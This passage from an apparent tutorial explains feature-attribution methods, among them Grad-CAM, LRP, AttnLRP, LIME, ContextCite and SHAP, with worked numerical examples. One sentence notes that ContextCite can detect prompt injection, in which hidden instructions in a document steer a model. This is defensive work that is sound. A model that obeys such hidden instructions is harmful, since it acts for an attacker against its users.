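1. Compute the gradient of the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", with respect to every cell of every map.
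2. Average these gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative cells to 0 and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose there are two maps. The first has a 4 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 in its bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right. The final map keeps only the 2, so it doesn't show the evidence against the class in the bottom right.

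The heatmap is also coarse. If the maps are 7 by 7 and the X-ray is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The scores don't add up to the prediction, and averaging the gradients over each map can make the heatmap misrepresent what the network used. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient, but its heatmap is less smooth.

Like other image heatmaps, Grad-CAM shows where in an image the network responded but not what it responded to (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*). A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lung can't tell from the heatmap whether the network responded to a shadow, an edge or a texture.

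### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces derivatives with a bookkeeping rule. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the prediction. Every unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until all of it has reached the inputs. A widely used version is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

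Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, which is divided among its inputs. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

In this example, a layer's inputs a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1 feed two units, A and B. The weights into A are 1.5 and 1, and the weights into B are 1 and −1. There are no biases, and ε is small enough to ignore. A has received a relevance of 0.8 from the layers above, and B has received 0.1.

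| | Contribution of a₁ | Contribution of a₂ | Total | Relevance to share | Passed to a₁ | Passed to a₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Unit B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum | | | | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The layer receives 0.9 and passes on 0.9. This is the conservation property, and if every layer has it, the input scores add up to the prediction. Unit B passes more to a₁ than it received because a₂'s contribution to B has the opposite sign from a₁'s.

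When contributions nearly cancel, the relevance passed to each input can become very large. Contributions of 2 and −1.99 total 0.01, so without ε the inputs would receive 200 and −199 times the unit's relevance. An ε of 0.09 cuts these to 20 and −19.9, but it also absorbs 90% of the unit's relevance. The γ-rule instead reduces the noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions, and the z⁺-rule does so by ignoring negative ones.

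Biases can also absorb relevance, which can cause the saturation problem again. A small network can reproduce the original lender's decisions by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). For the applicant with both advantages, the hidden unit returns ReLU(−1) = 0, so the ε-rule assigns the entire score to the constant 1 and nothing to income or the guarantor. Sarpong and Commey note that the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input for ReLU networks without biases.

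DeepLIFT avoids this by propagating differences from a reference input. Between the reference applicant (0, 0) and this one, the total entering the hidden unit falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and the unit's output falls by 1, from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in this total, 1/2, where a gradient method would use the slope, which is 0. Income and the guarantor again receive 1/2 each, and the method needs only one backward pass.

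Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. They present two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks return the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. DeepLIFT gives them different attributions, and so does LRP if its rule assigns no relevance to biases. In that case, LRP assigns x₁ and x₂ 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. If biases receive a share of the relevance, LRP assigns 3 and −1 in both networks, but these add up to 2, not 1. So in this example LRP can satisfy either completeness or implementation invariance, but not both. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

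The methods also differ in what they require and how long they take. In the table, a "pass" means one forward pass plus one backward pass.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost | Do the scores add up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, gradient times input | Gradients at the input | 1 pass | Not in general |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients at noisy copies of the input | 1 pass per copy | Not in general |
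| Integrated gradients | Gradients along the path | Usually 20 to 300 passes | Yes, within the approximation error |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional feature maps and their gradients | 1 pass | No |
| DeepLIFT | Every layer's values for the input and the reference | 1 pass, plus a forward pass for the reference | Yes |
| LRP | Every layer's values and weights, and a rule for each kind of layer | About 1 pass | Yes, apart from what biases and ε absorb |

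None of these methods works through a web page that returns only predictions. They also don't work directly on decision trees, whose predictions have zero gradient except where they jump from one value to another.

### Carrying relevance through attention

Today's language models are transformers. They represent each token as a list of numbers, and at each step they compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. An attribution method usually explains one of these logits. It can also explain the difference between two logits, for instance why the model scores "are" higher than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

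The distinctive part of a transformer is attention, which lets each position in the text draw information from others. For each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key from each available position. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of those positions' values, which contain the information to be passed on.

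*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention weights fall short as an attribution because they aren't specific to any one output and leave out everything that happens in the model's other layers.

LRP needs new rules for attention, because attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.8, the value is 5, and their product, 4, has a relevance of 4. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed treating the weight as a constant, so the value receives all the relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, a recent method for image transformers, does the same. This approach explains what information the model carried forward, but not why attention gave a particular position its weight.

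AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, divides the relevance equally, 2 to the weight and 2 to the value. The weight's share then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys. For softmax, they derive the rule Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′), where xᵢ is an input to softmax, sᵢ is the corresponding output and Rᵢ′ is that output's relevance.

Suppose the inputs to softmax are 2 and 0, so the first output is 0.88, and that output has a relevance of 2 while the other has none. The first input then receives 2 × (2 − 0.88 × 2), or about 0.48, the second receives nothing, and the remaining 1.52 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues consider this loss legitimate, because softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are 0, as if it contained a hidden bias. But the rule is gradient times input applied to softmax, so it saturates in the same way. With inputs of 10 and 0, almost all the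 attention weight is on the first input, and less than 0.001 of the relevance of 2 is passed back.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies AttnLRP's softmax rule as a source of error and shows that its equal split breaks implementation invariance. For example, if a network computes (a × b) × c, the equal split gives half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. If the network computes the same product as a × (b × c), half goes to a instead.

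*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that both the constant-weight version and AttnLRP amount to gradient times input with an altered backward pass. To run either one, a programmer only needs to change the local derivative at a few kinds of layer, and standard software computes the rest. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this shortcut on forecasting models.

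Each new architecture may still need its own changes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid these changes with DynamicLRP, which applies LRP's rules to the record of elementary operations that software already keeps to compute gradients. DynamicLRP runs the model forward, adds to that record the information LRP needs, and passes relevance backward through it.

Relevance passes through every unit on its way to the input, so AttnLRP scores internal units as well as tokens. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on a model that completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched off the unit associated with cold and activated one associated with dry climates, the completion became "Desert". Activating one associated with sweets instead gave "Candy Store". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) connects such internal scores into a graph to study why language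 models fail on benchmark questions. Building the graph normally takes one backward pass for each of the n internal targets, but processing the targets in batches of B reduces this to about n/B passes.

### Explaining a generated answer

Gradient methods can also be applied to text. Each token is represented as a list of numbers, so gradient times input multiplies each number by the output's derivative with respect to it, then adds up the products to give the token one score. Arras and colleagues note that plain gradients make none of LRP's simplifications, such as treating attention weights as constants, but explain the logit's rate of change rather than the logit itself.

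*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. It resembles Grad-CAM but uses the tokens' value vectors in place of an image's feature maps. At each step, it takes the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to an attention layer's output, which gives a weight for each component of that output. For each earlier token, it multiplies these weights by the token's values and by the attention paid to the token, adds up the products and sets negative totals to 0. It then combines the results from several layers.

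Grad-ELLM rescales the query–key scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them in place of the model's attention weights, because softmax often concentrates those weights on a few tokens. For three tokens with scores of 4, 3 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while Grad-ELLM uses 1, 0.75 and 0. This spreads the credit more evenly, but the attribution then describes a slightly different computation from the one the model performed.

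A whole answer is harder to explain than one token, because each token can depend on the tokens the model generated before it. For example, given the prompt "Ann has three boxes of four pens. She gives away five pens.", a model might write "She has 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left". The model's second sentence may depend mostly on the 12, which came from the first sentence of the prompt. Earlier methods apply an attribution method to each generated token, discard the scores of other generated tokens and add up the scores of the prompt tokens, so they miss the first sentence's indirect effect.

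*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a framework that traces the prompt's influence on a model's output, including influence that passes through text the model generated earlier. CAGE works with any attribution method that can score the influence of earlier text on each new token or sentence. It sets negative scores to 0 and rescales the rest so that the influences on each piece of generated text add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each route back to the prompt and adds up the products.

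| Influence on | "three boxes of four pens" | "gives away five pens" | "She has 12 pens" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She has 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "She has 7 left" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With these invented numbers, the direct scores for the final answer are 0.1 for the first sentence of the prompt and 0.3 for the second. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the 12, which raises the first sentence's score to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second's to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, reversing their ranking. For longer answers, if A is the square matrix of all direct influences, the total influences are A + A² + A³ + …, where Aᵏ covers routes with k steps. This sum equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so it is quick to calculate once the direct scores are available.

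Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. It assumes that influence multiplies along a route, and it removes negative scores, which represent evidence against a token, because they would cancel or change sign as they spread through the graph. They report more faithful attributions than with the direct scores alone. But the rescaling makes the influences on every sentence total 1 even if the underlying method found almost none, and an error in the scores for an early sentence carries over to the attributions for all later text that depends on that sentence.

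## Methods that remove features or fit a simple model nearby

Removal methods hide part of the input, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. They work with any type of model, but they are slower than most gradient methods because each test requires another run.

### Hiding one feature at a time

The simplest removal method is occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to check whether an image classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. It works like this:

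1. Run the model on the original image and note the score for the class.
2. Cover one region with a grey square and run the model again.
3. Give that region the drop in the score.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 based on how the map looked, as a good trade-off between sharp and smooth. A small square can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either ear is enough for a network to recognise a cat, covering one ear changes the network's output little.

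The loan model has the same problem. For the applicant with a high income and a guarantor, occlusion gives both features 0, because either one alone is enough for the same prediction. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) warn that removing features individually can give near-zero scores to correlated features that together matter a great deal.

An analyst could instead start with an empty application and add one feature at a time. This has the opposite weakness, as the stricter lender, which requires both advantages, shows:

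| Lender | Scores from hiding one feature | Scores from adding one feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original lender (either advantage is enough) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stricter lender (requires both) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

### Hiding many features at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid testing regions one by one. Their method, also called RISE, hides random combinations of them:

1. Draw a small grid, for example 7 by 7, and switch each cell on with a fixed probability, such as one half.
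2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges between the cells, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the cells that are off, and record the class score.
4. Repeat with many masks. A pixel's importance is the average class score, weighted by how visible the pixel was each time.

The small grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can make a network's score swing erratically. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of several sheep in which a network had also detected a cow, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

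RISE scores are easy to misread because a feature the model never uses can still score highly. If each feature of the loan application stays visible half the time, the applicant is approved whenever income or the guarantor is visible, so both features score 1. The postcode, which the formula never uses, scores 3/4 because three of the four ways to show or hide income and the guarantor lead to approval.

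Subtracting the average score when the feature is hidden fixes this. Income then gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the postcode gets 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. Covert and colleagues identify this difference as the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking if the masks keep every feature independently and with the same probability, so a RISE map can still show which pixels matter most, though not whether a pixel has no effect.

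### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is a global method, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. It needs a dataset with known outcomes:

1. Measure the model's error on the dataset.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, for example.
3. Measure the error again. The rise is the importance of that feature.
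4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Suppose the original lender's formula predicts repayment perfectly. Half the applicants have high incomes, and half have guarantors, independently of income. Shuffling income can change the score only for applicants without a guarantor, who are half the dataset. Half of them receive a different income level from their own, so the error rate rises from 0 to 0.25. Occlusion gave income 0 for the applicant with both advantages, whereas shuffling detects an effect because the dataset also contains applicants whose score depends on income.

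*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) extends Breiman's measure to any prediction model and distinguishes it from the common procedure of retraining the model without the feature and comparing the errors. Retraining involves two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. If a dataset includes both income and salary, a new model might do just as well without income even though the old one relied on it heavily.

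Shuffling can create applicants unlike any in the data, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the results can be highly misleading when features depend on one another.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also hides random combinations of features, but it summarises the results with a small linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

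1. Divide the input into components that can be on or off. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and "off" means greyed out.
2. Draw random masks that switch some components off, and run the model on each altered input.
3. Give each altered input z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. Inputs close to the original count most.
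4. Select at most K components with lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model g to the selected components by minimising the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))². Its coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the post headers, so its accuracy on this dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

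If we leave out the postcode, the loan applicant with both advantages has only four masks. If we weight them equally, the best linear model is 1/4 + 1/2 · income + 1/2 · guarantor. Each coefficient is the average score with that feature on (1) minus the average with it off (1/2).

| Income | Guarantor | Original lender's score | Linear fit | Score minus fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
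| On | Off | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| Off | On | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| On | On | 1 | 5/4 | −1/4 |

The fit is wrong by 1/4 on every row, and for the applicant it predicts 5/4, a score the lender never gives. In a linear model, the guarantor must add the same amount with or without a high income, but in the lender's scores it adds 1 without a high income and 0 with one. That difference of −1 is the interaction between the features, and each error in the table is a quarter of its size.

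The stricter lender produces the same two coefficients of 1/2, with an intercept of −1/4. Its errors are also 1/4 in size, but with opposite signs. So a user would need the errors, not just the coefficients, to tell whether a lender accepts either advantage or requires both. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled inputs and showing this to the user. This would warn the user that the fit is imperfect for both lenders, but a single measure of fit would be the same for each, so it wouldn't show which way the features interact.

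"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges two other limits of LIME. First, if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, no linear explanation may be faithful to it. Second, some behaviour can't be expressed in terms of the components chosen for the explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off can't show that the tone was responsible.

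### How kernel width and sampling change the answer

The kernel width σ determines how much weight the distant masks get. If D² is the number of hidden features and a = exp(−1/σ²), the four masks have weights of 1, a, a and a². Each of the original lender's coefficients is then a/(1 + a), and each of the stricter lender's is 1/(1 + a).

| Kernel width σ | Each coefficient, original lender | Each coefficient, stricter lender |
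| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LIME with a narrow kernel gives almost the same scores as occlusion, and those scores differ between the two lenders. A wide kernel gives credit to features that can substitute for each other, but it also makes the two lenders' scores similar. The width can also change the ranking of features. If the original lender adds 0.3 for a long residence, that feature's coefficient is 0.3 at every width, so residence ranks above income when σ is 1 and below it when σ is 2. Both rankings are valid because they describe the model over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

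Sampling is a separate source of variation. If LIME draws only three of the four masks for the original lender, a linear model fits them perfectly, but the scores depend on which mask is missing:

| Mask missing from the sample | Income | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |
| Only income on | 0 | 1 |
| Only guarantor on | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 |

A real run uses far more samples but also draws from far more masks. An image with 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ possible masks, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one of their timing tests. They consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples by closeness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A very narrow kernel may increase the sampling noise, since only the few samples near the input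 then have much influence. A simple check is to run LIME several times with different random samples and see whether the top features stay the same.

### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including all those above, differ only in how they remove features, which output they explain and how they summarise the results.

| Method | How it removes features | What it explains | How it summarises |
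| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero or grey | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Average score when the feature is visible |
| LIME for images | Sets them to a default such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Permutation importance | Draws values from the data | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
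| SHAP | Draws values from the data | One prediction | Average over all subsets of the other features |

Because the choices are independent, researchers can combine them freely, and an analyst can change one at a time to find out why two methods disagree. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by combining choices.

The choice of summary greatly affects how many times the model must be run. Removing 20 features one at a time takes 20 extra runs, one per feature. A summary that uses every subset of them takes 2²⁰ runs, about a million, so LIME, RISE and SHAP usually use a sample of the subsets.

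The summaries are also closely related. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's linear fit, without the lasso step, reproduces several of them if the user picks the right weights. Counting only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing gives the occlusion scores. Counting only the empty input and the inputs with a single feature gives the scores from adding one feature at a time. Equal weights give the Banzhaf values, so the coefficients of 1/2 in the loan example are Banzhaf values. Another set of weights gives the Shapley values. The choice of weights can therefore determine which sense of "essential" LIME measures.

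### Explanations as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including gradient methods, all fit a linear model to the original model around the input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear model has to match the original's predictions or its slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
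| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Input plus random noise | Predictions |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | Input with some features off | Predictions |

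Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from it. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another containing an input where its error is at least d. For the original lender's four masks, d is 1/4, measuring error as a plain difference. Occlusion amounts to a constant prediction of 1, which is exactly right when the applicant has at least one advantage but wrong by 1 when both are missing. The equal-weight fit has some error on every mask, but never more than 1/4.

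The best explanation therefore depends on the neighbourhood, which the user must choose because the theorem does not determine it. A bank that wants to know what happens if an applicant loses one advantage should use a narrow neighbourhood, while an auditor studying how the formula treats all combinations needs a wide one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that even a correct local explanation gives no tangible information about the model unless the user can also assume that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

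Han and colleagues propose, as a sanity check, that an explanation of a simple model should recover the model itself. If a score is 0.01 times income in thousands and the applicant earns 50,000, the model's weight on income is 0.01, but LIME's on–off coefficient is 0.5, the effect of having this income rather than none. Han and colleagues therefore say that LIME doesn't strictly approximate a model with continuous inputs when it explains that model through on–off components.

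They also note that, as far as they know, LIME implementations don't test the linear model on samples held back from the fit. The linear model can therefore overfit a small sample and match other nearby inputs badly.

### Removing sentences from a language model's context

Language models often answer from documents placed in front of the question, which researchers call the context. A user may want to know which sentences led to a particular claim in the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt the LIME approach to this problem:

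1. Split the context into sentences and choose a statement from the answer.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences and delete the rest.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model would have produced the same statement.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model with lasso. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

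In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to fit the linear model. Normally 32 measurements can't determine 98 coefficients. It works here because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and lasso favors solutions in which most coefficients are zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

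Random deletion also helps when the context repeats a fact. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact, and the probability of the statement is 0.95 when at least one of them is present and 0.05 when neither is. Deleting one sentence at a time gives both a score of 0, as with the loan applicant's two advantages. A linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a score of 2.94 on the converted scale, before lasso shrinks it.

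Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, a measure of similarity in meaning, and deleting sentences one at a time. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Both measures in the comparison score a method on how well it predicts the effect of deletions, which is what ContextCite fits its linear model to do, so the results are weaker evidence about other senses of importance.

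The scores measure how much each source influenced a statement, whether or not the source supports it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't back up the answer. This also makes the scores useful for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

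In longer answers, ContextCite can miss the indirect influence that CAGE was designed to trace. When ContextCite scores a later statement, it keeps the earlier part of the answer in place. If the model has already written "She has 12 pens", deleting the sentence about the boxes may hardly change what comes next.

ContextCite also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of prompts and responses. The method first trains a surrogate on many prompt-response pairs. The surrogate returns a number, called an energy, which is low when a prompt and response belong together. It learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, including pairs of fragments, so that it can't rely only on the general topic.

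They then train a second network, the interpreter, to choose the prompt sentences that a selected part of the response depends on. Training favors selections where the chosen sentences have low energy with that part and the remaining sentences have high energy, and it penalizes long selections. Once trained, the interpreter needs one pass per explanation and no further queries to the language model.

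This saves a lot of computation but changes what the scores mean. ContextCite deletes a sentence and measures the model's response, whereas the interpreter uses patterns the surrogate learned from other prompts. A prompt sentence may fit the answer perfectly even if the model would have written the same answer without it, so Rezaee and colleagues call their method observational attribution rather than causal modelling.

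## Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley methods score each feature by its average contribution to the model's prediction. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together could divide it.

A game consists of players and a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) of every group, or coalition, S. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the payoff with that player minus the payoff without, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount usually depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the players could join. When the formula is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S.

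The loan applicant has a high income and a guarantor, and a missing feature counts as 0. Under the original lender's formula, the empty coalition has a value of 0, and every coalition that includes the high income, the guarantor or both has a value of 1.

| Order of joining | Income adds | Guarantor adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor, then income | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

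The postcode adds 0 wherever it joins, so its Shapley value is 0, and including it leaves the other two scores unchanged.

Either advantage alone could have secured the loan, so whichever is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders removes this dependence on order and splits the credit equally. The resulting 1/2 is an average, since adding income changes the score by either 0 or 1.

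With n features there are n! orders, but a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual form of the formula:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With the postcode included, income adds 1 to the empty set (weight 1/3) and 1 to the set with only the postcode (weight 1/6). It adds nothing to the sets that contain the guarantor, so the total is again 1/2.

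### The axioms, and what they leave open

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency. The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry. Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy. A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity. If a game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

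The loan formula, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, shows how the axioms determine the answer. It is the sum of three games. The first has value 1 when income is present, the second has value 1 when the guarantor is present, and the third has value −1 when both are present. Income gets 1 from the first game and 0 from the second. In the third, symmetry and efficiency give each feature −1/2. By additivity, income's total is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. Every game can be broken down into games like these, each with a fixed value when all the features in a particular set are present and 0 otherwise, so the axioms determine the attributions for every game.

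But the proof takes the value function as given. If a missing feature varies as it does in the reference data from the earlier example, instead of counting as 0, the empty coalition is worth the average score, 0.75.

| Applicant | Income and guarantor, missing counts as 0 | Income and guarantor, missing varies as in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both advantages | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| High income, no guarantor | 1, 0 | 3/8, −1/8 |

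All four pairs of scores satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms determine unique scores only for a given value function. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the literature contains more than one such function.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the formula into a general tool for machine learning, which they called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They start from explanations of the form

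g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all fit this form, as do three earlier methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then ask for three properties. Local accuracy means that the explanation matches the prediction when every feature is present. Missingness gives 0 to features that the input lacks. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its score must not fall. For a given way of handling missing features, they conclude, only Shapley values have all three.

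They also claim that these properties make the symmetry axiom redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that consistency does not imply symmetry. Another is a rule that always adds income before the guarantor in the loan model. It gives income 1 and the guarantor 0, which satisfies all three properties but not symmetry, so the theorem needs symmetry as an extra condition. This small correction doesn't affect the SHAP formula.

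SHAP's value function is defined as the model's expected prediction given the values of the features in S, but the most common software fills in the other features without regard to those values.

### Making it computable

Exact Shapley values use all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, so each added feature doubles the work. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes exact computation as NP-hard. No known method always solves NP-hard problems in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

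That result concerns models in general, but Shapley values are easy to compute for some models. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). For a model that returns the largest of its n inputs, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm whose running time grows as n² instead of n · 2ⁿ.

For other models they offer KernelSHAP, which follows LIME's procedure but uses these weights:

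π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

Here s is the number of features present, and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, whereas these are highest for the smallest and largest coalitions. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite and the linear model must match the original model's output on both exactly.

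For the loan applicant, an exact match means an intercept of 0 and two coefficients that add up to 1. Within that constraint, the regression brings each coefficient as close as possible to 1, the score with that advantage alone, which gives 1/2 each. The equally weighted LIME fit had the same coefficients but predicted 5/4 for this applicant. With more features, the coefficients differ too. For example, if any one of three advantages is enough, an applicant with all three gets 1/4 for each under equal weights and 1/3 under the Shapley weights.

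With n features, fitting the regression to every coalition takes time that grows as 2ⁿ + n³, so KernelSHAP usually fits it to a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with the older method of sampling random feature orders. They tested both on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model to reach the same accuracy.

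TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the structure of decision trees. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that it uses the proportion of training examples that reached each leaf. Suppose a tree approves applicants with high incomes and sends the rest to a second question, which rejects those without a guarantor. If the coalition contains only the fact that an applicant has no guarantor, income is unknown, so TreeSHAP follows both branches. Half the training examples were approved for high income and half went to the second question, where this applicant would be rejected, so the coalition is worth 0.5. TreeSHAP evaluates the coalitions together, so its computation grows with the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with each feature.

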